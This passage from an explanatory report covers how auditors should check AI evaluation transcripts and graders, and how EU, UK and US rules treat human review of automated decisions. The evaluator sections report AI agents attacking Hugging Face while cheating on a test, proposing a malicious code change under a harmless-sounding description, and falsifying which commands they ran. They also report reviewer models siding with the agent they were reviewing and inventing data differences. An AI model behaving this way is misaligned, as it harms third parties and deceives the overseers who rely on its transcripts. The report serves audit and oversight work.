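The auditor can also make misbehaviour more common in the pile she reads. She can expect about one real case in the 200 ordinary unflagged transcripts alone. If she shuffles them with her 100 flagged transcripts and 100 low-confidence ones and hides the grader's verdicts, nearly one in five transcripts in the combined pile will contain misbehaviour.

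### How outside evaluators have divided the work

The UK government's AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. Staff first read a selection of failed attempts at ten tasks, then used programs and language models to look for the problems they had noticed. One model had refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, so its score was a poor measure of what it could do on those tasks. The institute acknowledged that it hadn't sampled transcripts for manual review in a way that would let it put statistical limits on how common each problem was. It also treated the language models' labels as accurate when reporting them. Because the first readings covered only failures, they couldn't reveal successes achieved by cheating.

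Kirgis and colleagues gave people a larger role in their study of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test with 50 tasks. They began with tasks that nearly every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged whether the failed answers should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 tasks. Removing these raised the average share of tasks that 13 models solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, this method may miss tests that accept wrong answers.

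Manual checking was much harder in the investigation that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

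The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and select passages to read. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. In both cases the investigators took some time to notice. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but that nobody could have covered so much material in six days without AI.

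GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it said the first reviewer may have overstated how worrying the behaviour was. Both reviewers ran on the same model, which had taken part in the attack, so the second was a poor check on the first.

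### What to ask the developer for

An auditor needs the raw transcripts, including the model's full instructions and the outputs of its tools, because a summary may leave out what she is looking for. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a model cheated without knowing what it was told to do. She should also ask for the model's written reasoning if it is available.

An auditor should also choose the sample herself, or at least know how the developer chose it. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the attack worked but not how typical the behaviour was. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised. To test how complete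 this collection was, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

To check the grader, the auditor needs the exact model version, the prompt and the rubric, along with the grader's input and verdict for each transcript. A developer's statement that its grader "agrees with humans 93% of the time" is of little use if the agreement was measured on an older version. The auditor should ask for the individual human labels, and ask how the developer selected the transcripts for labelling and whether it used the same ones to refine the rubric.

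Discarded runs can change the result more than any grading error. Evaluators often remove runs that crashed or stopped early, and for good reasons. But suppose the developer started with 10,400 runs and removed 400, of which 100 contained misbehaviour. If the rate in the remaining 10,000 is 3.0%, the true rate is 3.8%, and no sample from those 10,000 could reveal the difference. The auditor should ask for a list of every run, with the reason for each removal, and read some of the removed ones.

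Even a raw transcript may be false. In more than 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had experimented with making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. For the most serious findings, an auditor should compare the transcript with a record the model could not have changed, such as a server log on a separate machine.

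Developers may object that transcripts contain trade secrets or private data. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing personal details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and let outside researchers investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

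The terms of access also affect what an auditor can report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. In return, they could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they stated at the top of the report whether any removal had affected their conclusions. An auditor should get a written guarantee that she can make such a statement before she reads any transcripts.

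## What law and auditing standards require of human reviewers

European and British law requires human review mainly when a machine's output affects a particular person. Most of these rules do not cover a forecast that a foreign coalition will fall, or a grader's verdict on a test transcript. But they would apply if the visa section of the analyst's ministry bought automated forecasts of how likely each applicant is to overstay, and an official read the forecast before granting or refusing a visa. The law would then affect how much of the judgement had to be the official's own.

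### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some that public authorities use to assess people who want to enter the EU. The visa forecasts would probably count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rule on human oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

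The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

To show that it complies, the ministry could produce the official's training record, the system's error rates for different kinds of applicant, and evidence that he has time to read each file and is allowed to depart from the forecast. But neither article sets a standard for how many wrong forecasts he should catch. He could pass a course on automation bias and still approve everything the system proposes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of it is hard to enforce.

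The Act requires more than awareness when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The article doesn't bar the second person from seeing the first one's answer, although seeing it makes the second check much less useful.

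These duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the ministry starts using its visa system in 2027 and leaves it unchanged, it may therefore have until 2030.

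### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited organisations' ability to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision.

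A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability about someone's future behaviour. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, calculated that probability automatically, and according to the referring German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a "determining role", it significantly affected the applicant, even if a bank formally refused the loan.

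The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its method, and the bank usually couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the method worked. Treating the score as a decision places the duty to explain on the agency, which has the information.

Such a score is then unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, give one's point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected.

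### An official who nearly always follows the forecast

The visa forecasts are much like SCHUFA's scores: a company calculates a probability about a person from her data and sends it to someone else, who decides. A refusal clearly has a legal effect. The remaining question is how strongly the official draws on the forecast. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this was a question of fact in the SCHUFA case. The judgment gives no percentage above which a score becomes a decision.

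Overall agreement with the system is as poor a guide here as it was for the grader's reviewers. Suppose two officials each handle 1,000 applications, 100 of which the system marks as high-risk.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk applicants refused, out of 100 | 97 | 50 |
| Other applicants refused, out of 900 | 45 | 0 |
| Agreement with the system | 95% | 95% |

Like the banks, Official A nearly always refuses after a bad forecast, so the company's forecast is probably a decision under Article 22. That argument is much weaker for Official B, who rejects half of the system's warnings, even though she agrees with the system overall as often as Official A does.

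Official A might reply that he reads every file and that the forecasts are good. How a court would treat that is less clear, because the SCHUFA judgment doesn't cover a bank that examined each application carefully and still reached the same result. The ministry could test his claim by having him decide a random sample of cases before he sees the forecast. If he refuses 95% of high-risk applicants without it, the forecast is hardly determining his decisions, but it is if he refuses 50% without it and 97% with it.

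If the ministry calculates the forecasts itself, there is no separate company whose score could fall outside the rules, and the question is whether the official's refusal is solely automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, addressed this when the GDPR still applied there. It said that reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated if they routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). An official who agrees 97% of the time therefore needs records of his reasoning.

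Article 22 gives nobody a right to object when the minister nearly always follows forecasts about foreign coalitions, even if he relies on the system as heavily as Official A does. A forecast that a prime minister will leave office is about a person, but a decision to insure a project has no legal or similar effect on that prime minister.

In 2026 a European data protection authority fined a company for deactivating people's accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human assessment. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 people and that the company could still appeal. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, names the company as Uber and puts the fine at €825 million. Cases in which a person did approve the automated decision will be harder to judge.

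### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The main provisions, in full effect since 5 February 2026, lift the prohibition on most solely automated decisions but restrict those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions based on personal data, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

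LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, describes two roles for human review. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations also have to provide it under data protection law. A British visa office could have an official genuinely consider every case, or let the system decide and offer the safeguards, but it can't avoid both by having an official simply sign the system's decisions.

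The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can do so by regulation. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) proposes criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, and be able to influence the outcome. They should have the authority to alter the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

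These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks do not satisfy them. In an audit, by contrast, reading a random sample can be the best use of limited time. A sample of 300 refusals may give the ministry a good estimate of the system's error rate, but an applicant whose file nobody read has still received a solely automated decision.

Employers often misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers described their recruitment tools as support for human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making some decisions alone. In one case study, a manager can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She reads the green applications and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she has been trained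 to review every application and makes the final click. Candidates for the same job can therefore have different rights, depending on their scores.

The test is much weaker for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore seem not to count as entirely automated even if an officer had that opportunity and never used it. The "meaningful" test does apply to police and other law enforcement bodies, but they may omit the safeguards for reasons such as national security if they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

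The details could still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

### What financial auditors must do with a tool's results

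Financial auditors have the most developed rules for relying on tools. In June 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

Suppose a program compares a company's 200,000 sales with its orders and delivery records, and flags 400 that don't match. The auditor must investigate whether the flagged sales reveal an error in the accounts, a weakness in the company's controls or a risk she had overlooked. She can ask managers to explain the mismatches, but she needs evidence that their explanation is sound. If she uses the same analysis for more than one purpose, such as finding risks and testing the sales figure, she must design it to achieve each one.

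Under the American standards, an auditor who picks items because they look unusual may not project the results to the rest. The same limit applies to an evaluator who reads only flagged transcripts.

Another amendment covers electronic information, such as a bank statement, that the company received from outside and passed to the auditor. The auditor must understand where it came from and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent improper changes. An AI developer's auditor has at least as much reason to check transcripts this way, because the developer, and sometimes the model under test, could have altered them.

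The PCAOB relies on the auditor's judgement and records instead of setting a minimum accuracy for tools. Her records must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what she did and why, and she remains responsible for the opinion she signs.

In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, published guidance on AI in audits, with an example of how a firm might use an AI tool and advice on documenting it. The guidance adds no new requirements. Alongside it, the council reviewed how Britain's six largest audit firms approve automated tools before staff may use them, and found that the firms generally did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. A firm could therefore know that a tool had been approved and that many teams used it, without knowing whether those teams found more errors.

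### Audits of AI developers

US state legislators have also taken up AI auditing, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. As Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Such rules can exclude an auditor with a conflict of interest, but they don't specify how accurate an automated grader must be, how many human labels should support a reported rate, or whether anyone has to read the transcripts the grader didn't flag.

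The financial standards suggest that an auditor should check whether SB 315, or any similar law, gives her the raw transcripts, lets her test whether they are complete and unaltered, and requires the developer to disclose the grader's error rates on the model under audit. If the law doesn't specify any of these, she should agree on it with the developer in writing. Otherwise she could meet every formal requirement and still sign off on a misbehaviour rate that nobody has checked.

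### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and compared what they expected of people with research on what people can do. He thinks many oversight rules mistakenly assume that a reviewer can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. Experiments mostly find that people are bad at this, and explanations or warnings do little to help.

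His other objection is that a promise of human oversight can make a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt, and the reviewer then takes the blame for its errors. Suppose Official A must decide 200 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. When he wrongly refuses someone, the ministry can point out that a trained person with full authority reviewed the case. But he didn't choose the system, set its threshold or decide how many files he would receive. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

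The rules described above partly address this. Article 26 requires that reviewers have support as well as authority, and the ICO does not count a hurried click as review. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Even an official with plenty of time may be unable to tell a bad forecast from a good one.

A defender of human review can reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. Suppose the system rates an applicant as high-risk because she once overstayed by three weeks while she was in hospital. She needs someone who can listen to her, read the hospital's letter and change the result. This is also a more promising task for a human than approving hundreds of forecasts, because the applicant supplies a fact the system lacked, which gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the rating. The experiments that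 worry Green mostly test people who get no such information.

This reply is strong for reviews that an applicant requests. It is weaker for routine approval before a decision is issued, and it doesn't cover people who never challenge a refusal, either because they don't know they can or because they can't wait for a review. Review also provides accountability only if the person who answers for a decision could have prevented the mistake. The official can answer for ignoring the hospital's letter, but the managers who bought the system should answer for its error rate and his workload.

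Green wants to replace the reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight in two steps. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with their approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising way to address the weaknesses of the EU's rules.

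For the visa section, the evidence could come from a trial. The ministry might take 1,000 old applications, plant errors in 50 of the forecasts, and count how many of those errors its officials correct and how many sound forecasts they overturn. If they correct 10 errors and overturn 60 sound forecasts, the ministry shouldn't cite their review as a safeguard. Planted errors are useful because the ministry can see which visitors overstayed, but it never learns what the people it refused would have done.

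Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the institution rather than the reviewer, because only the institution can redesign the work. It would slow adoption, which is a drawback if the system is better than officials working alone, so the trial should include a group that decides without forecasts. Public approval is also difficult for intelligence agencies, which can't publish everything their systems do. A parliamentary committee with access to secret material could examine the trial instead, though outsiders would have to trust its conclusion.
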